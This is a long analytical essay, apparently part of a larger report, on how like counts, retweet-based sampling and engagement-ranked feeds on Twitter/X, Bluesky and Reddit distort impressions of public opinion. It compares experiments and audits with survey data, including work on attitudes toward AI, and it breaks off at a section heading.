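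Music Lab participants chose which songs to play, then whether to download each one. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and concluded that other people's choices affected only which songs participants played. In the ranked version, participants downloaded 40% of the songs they played when they could see counts and 39% when they could not. The results for older participants fit this conclusion less well. They downloaded 19% with counts and 14% without, though the chart may have led them to better songs.

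If Krumme and colleagues are right that the counts mostly changed which songs people heard rather than how much they liked them, dividing downloads by plays would remove much of the distortion. The ratio is also a reasonable measure of liking, because it had a correlation of about 0.9 with songs' star ratings. Platforms that record how many people saw a post can similarly calculate likes per view, and a chatbot company can calculate thumbs-up per answer. But likes per view has a weakness that the Music Lab ratio mostly avoids, because a personalised feed shows a post mainly to people likely to approve of it, which raises the ratio without making the post more popular with everyone else.

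### From songs to opinions

In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied something closer to opinions about public affairs than musical taste is. They used comments on a website similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, the researchers randomly divided more than 100,000 new comments into three groups. They gave each comment in one group an artificial up-vote, each in another an artificial down-vote, and those in the third no artificial vote.

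Users were more likely to up-vote a comment that already had the artificial up-vote. A comment with the artificial down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also attracted more up-votes. On balance, these comments ended up with slightly higher scores than the untouched ones, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Muchnik and colleagues attributed the pattern to any early vote making people more likely to vote, and to people's general preference for voting up.

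In Pólya's urn, luck favours each colour equally often, so its effects cancel out over many runs. They would not cancel out on this website, because lucky comments kept some of their advantage while unlucky ones recovered, which pushes the average score up. A visible tally can therefore exaggerate approval across a whole site as well as distort the scores of individual comments. Someone trying to manipulate the scores would also get more from a fake up-vote than from a fake down-vote.

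In *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), Macy and colleagues applied the parallel-worlds design to political positions rather than votes on comments. They asked Democrats and Republicans about issues on which the parties had no familiar stance. In some worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had been more inclined to agree so far. Democrats and Republicans disagreed much more in these worlds than among participants who answered alone, and a position that Democrats favored in one world could be favored by Republicans in another.

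A pollster who questioned the people in one of these worlds would have found a partisan divide and reported their answers correctly. But it would be a mistake to attribute the divide to the parties' deeper values, because a few early answers could have reversed it. Likes might similarly reflect opinions accurately, even though earlier likes had helped to form those opinions.

### Feeds that choose what people see

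In the experiments so far, participants saw either everyone's choices or none. A social media feed shows only a selection, and people use it to judge what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies of this, with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Ranking by engagement filled the feeds with political posts that were moral, emotional and favourable to the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal it was to post such things, and this misperception was linked to a greater intention to post them. The feeds caused the misperception, but it is less certain that the misperception increased the intention to post, because researchers can randomly assign feeds but not beliefs. People who intend to post also may not do so.

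The studies also tested a bridging algorithm, which favours content that people who usually disagree both approve of. It reduced the amount of partisan and emotional material, but participants then underestimated how common some of it was, so a calmer feed does not necessarily give a more accurate picture of the public. A field experiment on the platform Bluesky around the 2024 US election also found that engagement ranking made users worse at perceiving norms, according to Northwestern University (2026).

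*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) studies how a feed affects people's own beliefs. The researchers first had 497 Americans vote on 72 short arguments, twelve on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The others were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, so the researchers could later check who had been right. Participants had a 57% chance of up-voting an argument that agreed with their existing view and a 24% chance of up-voting one that did not. Toxic posts attracted more votes overall.

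A further 995 people then gave their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, read three posts on each topic and gave their beliefs again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five rules for choosing the posts:

- Random choice.
- Engagement ranking, which picked the posts with the most votes, up and down combined.
- Personalised engagement ranking, which picked the posts with the most up-votes from the reader's own political side.
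- Bridging-based ranking, which picked the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative up-votes.
- "Intelligence-based" ranking, which picked posts that the other side had up-voted and the reader's own side had tended to pass over. The idea was to surface good arguments that the reader would otherwise miss.

For the forecasts, the researchers measured the squared distance between belief and outcome, both for the group's average belief and for each person. July 2023 was the hottest on record, so if a group's average belief had risen from 60 to 65, its squared error would have fallen from 1,600 to 1,225. For matters of opinion, they measured consensus, meaning how far the spread of beliefs had narrowed. They then drew thousands of groups of 100 people from each condition and calculated how often a group from one condition did better than a group from another, with 50% meaning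 a tie.

| Compared with | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence-based gave better group accuracy | Intelligence-based gave better individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement ranking | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement ranking | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based ranking | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based ranking | 33% | – | – |

Personalised engagement ranking, which most resembles a commercial feed, did worse than the other four on consensus and accuracy. It also received the most up-votes and the fewest down-votes, and its readers rated the posts as more insightful than the other readers did. If people judge a chatbot's answers in the same way, a high rating for insight is weak evidence that an answer left them better informed.

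Readers found the posts under ordinary engagement ranking the least civil and the most emotional, yet it far outperformed the rule designed for accuracy. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based rule improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", but this is true only of the personalised version. Bridging produced less consensus than showing people posts at random.

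The results for particular rules, whether favorable or unfavorable, are not very secure. There were only three forecasts, and a rule could look accurate because its top posts happened to argue for the right answer. Each condition had about 200 people, so the thousands of groups of 100 were largely the same people reshuffled, and the percentages don't show how a new sample would behave. The results also varied considerably by topic. Lorenz-Spreen describes the rules as "highly simplified" in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026). The gap between what readers liked and what informed them is more useful for judging approval as a measure, though it too comes from this one experiment.

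### New songs and old convictions

Music Lab and the party experiment deliberately used material on which people had no settled view. Someone choosing between bands called Hydraulic Sandwich and Stunt Monkey has little to go on except the download count. By contrast, most adults have heard a great deal about abortion or gun control before they see a tally beside a post about either topic. The stakes in the experiments were also low. In the original Music Lab experiments, at least half of the participants played no more than one song, and at least half downloaded nothing.

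Salganik and colleagues suspected that their experiment understated social influence, because it left out advertising, critics and conversations with friends. That is plausible for music. But the experiment may overstate social influence on settled attitudes, since Krumme and colleagues found that the download counts seem to have lost most of their influence once people had heard a song for themselves. Burton and colleagues did find that three posts could shift people's answers, even on religion and other familiar subjects. They asked again right after people saw the posts, though, so we don't know whether the shift lasted until the next day.

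These experiments therefore give little reason to think that seeing a like count changes many people's minds about abortion, but the count could still mislead an observer. Suppose a hundred posts defend abortion rights and every reader's opinion is fixed. Early luck could decide which post gets 100,000 likes, and a journalist who quoted it as typical of its side might be quoting an argument that most supporters would put differently. Adding up the likes on all the posts from each side would reduce this problem, much as averaging the eight worlds did in Music Lab, but it would not correct for who chooses to click.

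Many stories about online reaction concern newer subjects than abortion. Few people can have had a firm opinion ready when Cracker Barrel changed its logo or Bernie Sanders bought a beach house. Reacting to news like this is probably more like choosing an unknown song, and an early run of likes can more easily influence both what people see and the opinions they form.

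## Comparing social media posts and retweets with opinion surveys

In 2019 a racist photo linked to the governor of Virginia surfaced online. Social media users condemned him almost unanimously, and leading politicians told him to resign. But a poll found that Virginians leaned towards his staying, Black Virginians especially (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, 2025). The experiments with songs and party positions help explain how online reactions can come to differ from what most people think. To measure that difference on a real subject, we need to compare the reactions with a survey.

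### How researchers turn retweets into percentages

Retweet-based sampling is a shortcut for studying opinion on a subject that has drawn too many posts to read. Suppose a researcher wants to know what people think of a proposed tax. They choose keywords and dates and collect every matching public post. They then either keep only the most retweeted posts or count each post once for every retweet. People or software sort the posts by the opinion expressed, and the researcher reports the share on each side. The idea is that a retweet is a kind of vote, so a widely shared post should count for more than one nobody shared.

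Suppose 1,000 people write one post each about the tax. Nine hundred of the posts are moderate and get one retweet each, and 100 are extreme and get 20 each. Extreme posts are then 10% of all posts but get 2,000 of the 2,900 retweets, or 69%. A researcher who read the 100 most retweeted posts would find that all of them were extreme. The share would fall to half in the top 200 and a fifth in the top 500, so the result would depend heavily on how many posts the researcher read, which is unrelated to what people think.

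We can't tell from the retweet counts whether 69% is an exaggeration. The 100 extreme users may have produced all 2,000 retweets of their posts by each sharing 20 of the others' posts. If the moderates also retweeted only one another, just 10% of the people involved would be extreme. Alternatively, 2,000 new people may each have shared one extreme post and 900 new people one moderate post, in which case 2,100 of the 3,900 people involved, or 54%, took the extreme side. Counting the different people who retweeted would distinguish these cases, but it would still leave out everyone who read the posts and did nothing.

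Sampling posts at random removes the extra weight given to retweets, but it still samples posts rather than people. Twitter, now X, used to give researchers a random 1% sample of all tweets. In *Sampling Content from Online Social Networks*, Zafar, Bhattacharya and colleagues found that some users tweeted more in order to appear in the sample more often.

In *How Twitter Data Sampling Biases U.S. Voter Behavior Characterizations*, Yang, Hui and Menczer compared two ways of sampling accounts, using about 60 million tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections from 3.5 million accounts. One sample consisted of the accounts behind randomly chosen tweets, and the other of accounts chosen at random. For comparison, they also identified 8,092 likely voters from photos people had posted of themselves wearing "I Voted" stickers or something similar. More than 65% of the accounts chosen through their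 tweets had posted over a hundred times about the election, compared with at most 12% of the voters and of the randomly chosen accounts. The accounts chosen through their tweets were also more likely than the voters to share unreliable news and behave suspiciously.

Counting people rather than posts is therefore an easy improvement, and chatbot companies can make it too. If a few heavy users leave most of the thumbs-up ratings, a company can weight each user equally, because it knows which account each rating came from.

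### Who writes and who only reads

For *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* (McClain, Widjaya and colleagues, 2021), the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 2,548 adult Twitter users from a panel it had recruited by drawing home addresses at random. Of these, 1,026 gave a valid username, which let the researchers compare their survey answers with their tweets. Over three months in 2021, the most active quarter of users produced 97% of the tweets. Only 14% of this group's tweets were original posts, while 49% were retweets and 33% were replies. In the survey, 64% of users said they used Twitter mostly to see what others were saying, and 7% said they used it mostly to express their own views.

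Even the active quarter attracted little attention. They posted 65 times a month on average and received 37 likes and one retweet. A list of the hundred most retweeted posts on a subject therefore probably contains more posts by politicians, journalists and celebrities than by people like them. Ordinary users probably take part mainly by retweeting these posts. *Politics on Twitter* (Bestvater, Shah and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this. Politicians and public officials made up only 1% of the accounts that Pew's users followed, but 20% of the accounts followed by at least 20 of them.

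Bestvater and colleagues also used software to pick out the political tweets in a year of posts by Pew's users. Eight per cent of original tweets were political, as were 26% of replies, 42% of quote tweets (retweets with a comment added) and 44% of retweets. A researcher who collected retweets would therefore find more than five times as much politics as one who collected original posts by the same people. Neither researcher would be wrong about what they had collected, but they would come away with very different ideas of how much Americans care about politics. (The year included a presidential election and the start of a new administration, so all four figures may be higher than usual.)

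Age made an even bigger difference. People aged 50 and over were 24% of the users but wrote 78% of the political tweets, about eleven times as many per person as younger users. The political opinion expressed on Twitter was therefore mostly that of older people, even though most users were under 50.

A small minority of social media users produces most of the political content, and most users read it without contributing. Oswald, Schulz and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *The Tip of the Iceberg* and describe this imbalance as consistent "across time, platforms, and cultural contexts". They argue that it misleads ordinary users as well as researchers. Iyer (2025), in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, adds that politicians may then act on the researchers' mistaken conclusions.

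Oswald and colleagues propose, among other remedies, showing people how many users viewed a post as well as how many shared it. *Unveiling the drivers of active participation in social media discourse* applies a similar idea to research, using viewing data for 17 million pieces of content from a polarised Twitter debate to calculate what share of the audience engaged at all, which engagement counts alone can't show. View counts still don't reveal whether the silent viewers had the same opinions as the people who posted.

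The two groups often differ. Zhao and colleagues studied r/politics, a large Reddit forum where members post links to news stories. They classed 74.4% of the linked content as liberal, but only 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal. The gap is only suggestive, because the researchers classified links by the news outlet's leaning, and a conservative can post a story from a liberal newspaper.

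Their survey of members of twelve political forums, which produced 439 responses, offers an explanation. Participants who thought that most of the forum disagreed with them said they would stay silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as those who thought they were in the majority. When people with an unpopular opinion keep quiet, the opinion looks rarer than it is, so more of them keep quiet. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence. Participants were also less willing to upvote posts expressing minority opinions, so counting votes instead of posts would not solve the problem. Reddit doesn't show who upvoted a post, which suggests that fear of disapproval is only part of the explanation. Chatbot users rate answers without seeing a tally, so they have less reason to hold back.

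Hostility also affects who joins in. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (2025), researchers placed 520 Americans in private Reddit communities and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. People who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful tended to post nothing, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse*. But among those who did post, people who saw the discussion that way tended to write more comments. The comments in an angry thread therefore probably come from the people least put off by anger.

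### When the active minority leans the other way

Adjusting for the makeup of a platform's users could make an estimate of public opinion worse, because the people who post about an issue may differ from the platform's users as a whole. About 60% of American Twitter users leaned Democratic in 2019 and 35% leaned Republican, so an analyst might give Republican tweets extra weight. But Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, estimated that the people tweeting about gun control were 41% Democratic and 59% Republican. If they are right, the extra weight would increase the error on that issue.

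Their method works backwards from a survey. In a 2019 poll, 86% of Democratic men and 92% of Democratic women said that controlling gun violence was more important than protecting gun rights. Among Republicans, 20% of men and 26% of women said so. To simplify, we can average the sexes, which gives 89% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans. If a share *d* of the people tweeting about guns are Democrats and the rest are Republicans, then

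share favouring control = 0.89*d* + 0.23(1 − *d*).

Now suppose that software sorts the tweets and finds 50% of users in favour of control. The only value of *d* that fits is 41%. If the people tweeting had matched Twitter's users as a whole, about 65% of them would have favoured control. (The 50% is invented, to reproduce the published party split. Pokhriyal and colleagues used eight survey questions, about three million tweets and a statistical model that allows for noise, and they estimated men and women separately.)

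The model's weak point is its assumption that Democrats who tweet about guns have the same views as other Democrats. Keen supporters of gun rights may tweet more, whichever party they belong to, and the model would then count gun-owning Democrats as Republicans. It did well on simulated data, but the researchers had built the same assumption into the simulation. Errors in classifying the tweets could also skew the results. In the simplified version above, software that labelled tweets by tossing a coin would also find 50% support, which would lead to the same estimate that 41% of the crowd were Democrats.

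Still, the direction is plausible. Pew found that Republicans were 3.4 times as likely as Democrats to say they visited websites about guns, and a separate method that guessed users' sex from their profiles also showed that men were overrepresented. Pokhriyal and colleagues say the findings need more checking. I would put little weight on the exact split, but there is still reason to be cautious about adjusting, because the people who discuss a topic can differ from the platform's users in one direction while those users differ from the public in another.

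### When Twitter followed the polls

Researchers can still use Twitter to follow changes in opinion, and some have done it well. For *Validation of Twitter opinion trends with national polling aggregates*, Bovet, Morone and Makse (2016) collected 171 million tweets that mentioned Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump between June 2016 and the presidential election in November. They used partisan hashtags, such as #ImWithHer and #MAGA, to label about a million tweets as supporting one side, then trained software on these to classify the rest. Each day, they assigned each user to the candidate most of that user's tweets favoured, and compared the daily split with the *New York Times* average of national polls.

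Bovet and colleagues smoothed the Twitter figures over 13 days and allowed for a 10-day delay in the polls, which gave a correlation of 0.93 between the two series. They recognised that choosing the delay and the scale after seeing all the data makes a good match easier to get. So they repeated the exercise using only the data up to 1 September, then forecast the poll average a week ahead until election day. Their typical error was 0.40 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for assuming that the polls would stay at their summer average and 1.19 for extending the trend of the previous three weeks. Comparing the forecast with a guess that next week's average would equal this week's would have been a harder test, since poll averages move slowly. But the forecast did catch reversals that the trend line missed.

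The care Bovet and colleagues took in classifying users seems to have mattered. When they only counted how many users mentioned each candidate, or added a measure of positive and negative emotion, the results mostly put Trump ahead while the polls had Clinton ahead. Counts of mentions seem to measure attention more than support. Bovet and colleagues cite an earlier study of the 2008 election, in which O'Connor and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between mentions of Barack Obama and his standing in the polls, but mentions of his opponent, John McCain, also went up when Obama's ratings did.

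Results on other subjects have been less consistent. Cody and colleagues, whose Twitter measure followed Obama's approval rating, also compared the emotional tone of tweets with yearly Gallup polls on six topics. Tone tracked opinion of Iraq, Iran and religion, but had no significant relationship with opinion of Afghanistan or immigration. When satisfaction with America's position in the world rose, tweets containing "usa" became more negative. Nobody could have told from the tweets alone which topics would match the polls. Each topic had only seven years of data, so some of the matches and mismatches may be luck.

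*Modeling Political Activism around Gun Debate via Social Media* (2024) found that the relative size of the two sides of the gun debate on Twitter, along with social and economic data, helped to predict a state's gun policy. This isn't quite evidence about public attitudes, because legislators respond to people who organise and complain, and those may be the same people who tweet. A sample of the most vocal citizens could therefore predict policy better than a sample of everyone.

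### Why a matching trend does not give the level

A correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. It stays the same if we add 20 points to one of them or divide it by five. Bovet and colleagues had to do something like this to put Twitter and the polls on the same scale. Their best fit was

Clinton's share in the polls = 0.415 + 0.185 × her share of Twitter users.

By this formula, Clinton's share in the polls would have been 60% if every Twitter user had supported her and 41.5% if none had. A ten-point swing on Twitter corresponded to less than two points in the polls. Both numbers in the formula came from fitting it to the polls, so without the polls, the Twitter data could have shown that Clinton was gaining but not how much support she had. Bovet and colleagues say that Twitter cannot supply the exact percentages.

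Their own figures show how badly it would have done. Depending on how one counts supporters, Clinton was either far behind or far ahead:

| What is counted | Clinton | Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with one side's hashtags | 24% | 76% |
| Users who posted those tweets | 42% | 58% |
| Users classified afresh each day, on average | 58% | 42% |
| Users classified once for the whole period | 70% | 30% |

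These percentages exclude tweets and users that could not be assigned to either side. Clinton later won 51% of the votes cast for the two candidates but lost the electoral college. Trump's supporters tweeted more than Clinton's, 3.9 times a day compared with 2.6, so he did better the more a method favoured active users. He was ahead among users with at least 67 tweets in the collection.

Most of the movement in the Twitter trend came from Clinton supporters joining in or going quiet. Their daily number varied about twice as much as the number of Trump supporters. On 28 October, the director of the FBI told Congress about newly found emails that might bear on the bureau's investigation of Clinton. Trump's share on Twitter jumped, mainly because her supporters tweeted less. The Twitter measure may have captured a real loss of enthusiasm without anyone changing sides. Polls may have picked up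 some of the same effect if discouraged supporters were less willing to answer pollsters, and Bovet and colleagues suggest treating the close match between Twitter and the polls as a warning about the polls.

An election forecast has to estimate the level of support correctly, and forecasts from Twitter have a poor record. Yang, Hui and Menczer note that an early paper by Tumasjan and colleagues reported that the number of tweets reflected the result of a German election. But Gayo-Avello's 2012 review of the field was critical. For the German federal election of 2013, Jungherr and colleagues found that the strongest correlation between any party's daily mentions and its polls was 0.28. When they counted supportive and hostile hashtags instead, the strongest relationship was negative, at −0.56 for the Greens.

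Predicting the winner of an election doesn't show that a method measured public opinion accurately. In 2016, crude counts of mentions and hashtags had Trump ahead, and he became president. But those counts were used to estimate national support, and Clinton won more votes nationally.

### What Twitter studies concluded about attitudes to AI

Researchers have used the same methods to study what people think of artificial intelligence. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, analysed Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They concluded that people mostly associated AI risk with existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and that this association became popular after late 2014. They attributed the association to experts speaking out rather than to any disaster.

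How far that conclusion applies depends on which tweets it is based on. Well-known people would dominate a sample chosen by retweets because they have the most followers, and experts would appear to lead the discussion whatever everyone else thought. A random sample would be better evidence about the discussion, but it would still show which risks people mention when they tweet about AI and danger, not how many people fear those risks. Someone worried about losing their job to a machine may never describe it as an AI risk, or tweet about it at all.

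In *Exploring the dynamics of interaction about generative artificial intelligence*, Hara, Kim and colleagues compared experts' posts on X with replies from members of the public. This is a sensible way to study how experts and laypeople talk to each other. But the people who replied had seen an expert's post and cared enough to answer, so they are an unusual part of the public.

Tweets and surveys can also differ on how groups compare. One earlier analysis of people tweeting about AI found that experts and other users were both positive, but experts less so. Surveys have found the opposite. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a survey of 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, in which the experts were more optimistic. In the United States, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*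 (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) also found a wide gap in enthusiasm between the two groups, though both wanted more personal control over AI and worried about too little regulation. These studies defined experts differently and were done at different times, so sampling may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal does at least show that when different sorts of people choose to post, comparing groups on Twitter is no more reliable than estimating a percentage from tweets.

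Kouloukoui, De Marcellis-Warin and Warin (2025), in *Balancing risks and benefits*, avoided mismatched dates by surveying 1,013 people in 2018 and 1,000 in 2021 and analysing about 7.5 million tweets from the same years. Most respondents were concerned about changes to jobs (89%), privacy (87%), cyberattacks (87%), the dehumanisation of services (86%) and job losses (82%). Only 12% had confidence in how the government managed cybersecurity, and 13% in how it managed privacy. The tweets also contained a good deal of worry, and ethics and the use of algorithms were prominent topics.

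Both sources broadly showed that people were uneasy. The agreement is reassuring but loose, since nearly any collection of tweets about a new technology will contain some worry. The tweets were most useful for learning what people brought up without being asked. They could not have supplied the 12% or the 13%, because a count of tweets about government and privacy leaves out everyone who never tweeted about either.

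The data in the joint study stop in 2021, and Neri and Cozman's stop in 2018. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people have since formed their opinion of AI by using it. If a current survey finds different attitudes from those in the tweets, the sampling may have been bad, or people may have changed their minds.

### Surveys go wrong as well

Defenders of social media data can fairly reply that surveys also rely on a self-selected minority and include unclear questions. Pokhriyal and colleagues note that survey participation has been falling and accuracy has suffered. The vaccine surveys showed that even an estimate based on 250,000 responses a week can be wrong by 17 percentage points. In Pew's Twitter research, only about 40% of the users surveyed gave a valid username, and they may tweet differently from those who didn't.

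The questions can be just as troublesome. The gun poll asked whether it was more important to protect gun rights or control gun violence, which is awkward for anyone who wants both. In the AI survey, between 82% and 89% of people were concerned about each of the five risks above. They may have worried about all five about equally, but people also tend to agree that a danger is worrying when an interviewer names it. Figures this similar don't show which risks matter most to them.

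People can also be wrong about themselves. Among the Twitter users who told Pew that their account was private, or that they weren't sure, 83% had a public profile. Records of what people do are often better than their survey answers about it.

Surveys, though, usually estimate the share of a population that holds an opinion more accurately, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. The Twitter counts from 2016 put Clinton's share anywhere from 24% to 70%. By the fitted formula, the polls had her at about 52% on average over the campaign, and she got 51%.

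Researchers can use surveys and social media posts together. Valentino, who co-wrote the gun-control study, hopes that methods like theirs will make it possible to track opinion with fewer expensive surveys, according to Barath (2023), in *Study cautions that opinions drawn from social media are skewed*. A survey would measure the level of opinion, and researchers would use tweets to estimate changes in the weeks until the next one. The combination is most likely to fail when people most want a quick answer, just after a big event such as the FBI director's letter, because one side may suddenly post less.

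## Audits and field experiments on ranked feeds

People who post about politics differ from people who only read, and a ranked feed then selects which posts readers see. If the ranking favours angry posts, the public will look angrier than the posts as a whole would suggest. Researchers can't measure how much the ranking contributes by counting likes on angry posts, because users may have chosen to follow angry people. They have to compare a user's ranked feed with what the same user would have seen without the ranking.

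### An audit of Twitter's choices

Milli and colleagues compared ranked and chronological feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and published the results in a journal in 2025. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets, shuffled together. Since everyone rated both sets, differences between people can't explain the results.

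The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, participants felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Participants may have misjudged some authors' moods, but the language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar results when it labelled the same tweets.

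Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. This agrees with Twitter's own A/B tests, in which people spent more time on the platform when it ranked their feeds. But participants liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Ranking by engagement therefore did worse on the tweets that people would read to learn about public opinion.

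The researchers predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter presumably wanted them to come back. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed. Readers of ranked tweets reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the values that posts express in a later study of 715 American X users, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They attribute the mismatch between feeds and users' values to tensions in engagement itself, and call engagement at best an indirect proxy for what users say they value.

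One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then keeping the ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's.

Almost all of the drop in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The drop in partisanship came mainly from removing the other side's tweets, and readers felt no better about their opponents than they did after reading Twitter's selection. People asked to choose their own feed seem to remove what offends them and keep what would offend the other side, so asking people what they want does not correct their preference for agreeable material.

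The simulation could only choose from about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without political hostility, they greatly reduced hostility without adding tweets from the reader's own side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, so the exact figures may not apply to the whole platform.

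### What Bluesky users thought others would accept

Milli and colleagues could observe Twitter's algorithm but not change it. Bluesky, a similar platform, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 active Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and randomly assigned them to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election:

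- A chronological feed, with the newest posts first.
- An engagement feed, which took the platform's most popular posts and picked those most like the posts the user had engaged with before.
- A "diversified extremity" feed, which started from the engagement feed's choices. Among political posts, it moved down toxic ones and those from accounts that had posted more than five times in a day, and moved up constructive ones.

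Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the 80% may apply only to outrage.

The researchers also measured how well participants understood what other users found acceptable. Nobody keeps a record of that, so they asked everyone two questions, both on a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). One was how appropriate other people on Bluesky would feel it was for the participant to post toxic political content. The other was how appropriate the participant felt it was for other people to post it. Then

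error = what a participant thinks others accept − the average of what all participants say they accept.

Suppose a participant guesses −30 and the true average is −20. The error is −10, which means the participant thinks other users are stricter than they are.

Users of the engagement feed guessed that toxic posts were less acceptable to others than users of the chronological feed did, by about 5 points. Brady and colleagues had expected the reverse, because engagement users saw more toxic posts. In one version of the analysis, the engagement group's guesses were about 3 points too low and the chronological group's were about 2 points too high, though the chronological group's error could be chance. (Northwestern's summary quotes Brady describing the error the other way round, but the published figures and Kellogg Insight agree that engagement users underestimated others' tolerance.) Brady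 suggests that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess.

The engagement feed also seems to have changed people's own standards. Its users rated toxic posts about 4 points less acceptable than the chronological group did. Comparing each group's guesses with its own members' views, rather than with everyone's average, would shrink the difference between the two feeds from about 5 points to about 1. A referee who peer-reviewed Brady and colleagues' plan warned that a feed could change the norm as well as people's beliefs about it, in which case researchers might mistake a real change in standards for a misperception.

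Participants made much larger errors about how common toxic posts were. The researchers measured these errors by asking participants what percentage of Bluesky content was toxic and political, then subtracting the percentage that software found in the platform's public posts. Before the election, the chronological group's estimates were roughly 33 percentage points too high. The engagement group's estimates were nearly 4 points lower, and so more accurate, even though its feed contained more toxic posts. Brady and colleagues describe a fall in their combined score for such estimates as a loss of accuracy, but most of the estimates in that score were far too high, so a lower score seems to mean a smaller error.

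The case that engagement ranking distorts how people see others therefore rests more on the finding that users of the engagement feed thought the two parties disliked each other more, particularly after the election.

The feeds had no significant effect on what participants liked, shared or posted. But participants engaged with political, moral or emotional posts so rarely that the study could have missed a 50% increase. It could rule out only very large changes, such as a doubling for some kinds of content.

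After the election, users of the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. However, the diversified feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although the researchers had designed it to contain more. The software had counted some outrage-filled posts as constructive because they gave reasons. The rule against frequent posters had also demoted people who wrote a lot of reasoned argument. Designers who replace engagement with another score still need to check what that score measures.

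### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A feed might also change opinions about politics itself. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in summer 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

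About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately:

| | Stayed chronological | Turned algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Turned algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of Republican issues among policy priorities | 38% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
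| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% | 23% | 22% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33% | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8% | 12% | 10% | 10% |

People who turned the algorithm on became more conservative on all three political questions, and their answers ended up close to those of people who had been using it all along. People who turned it off hardly changed, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because that group was three times the size of the first.

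Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and pushed down traditional news outlets. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed after the user turns the algorithm off. This would explain why turning it off had so little effect.

I find this explanation convincing but not conclusive. People who had chosen the chronological feed, which wasn't the default, may be easier or harder to influence than other users. The effects were also modest, at 0.12 standard deviations for a combined measure of political opinions. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other).

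Still, the experiment shows that ranking can change the attitudes that people use it to measure. As in the experiment on party positions, a survey could measure people's opinions correctly without showing what had shaped them. If X users' likes and survey answers both became more conservative, the algorithm might have caused both changes.

The result also complicates the Twitter audit, which used tweets from accounts that participants followed as its baseline. If earlier rankings had encouraged them to follow partisan accounts, the baseline already included some of the algorithm's influence, and the audit understated the total. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

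### Five attempts at a friendlier feed

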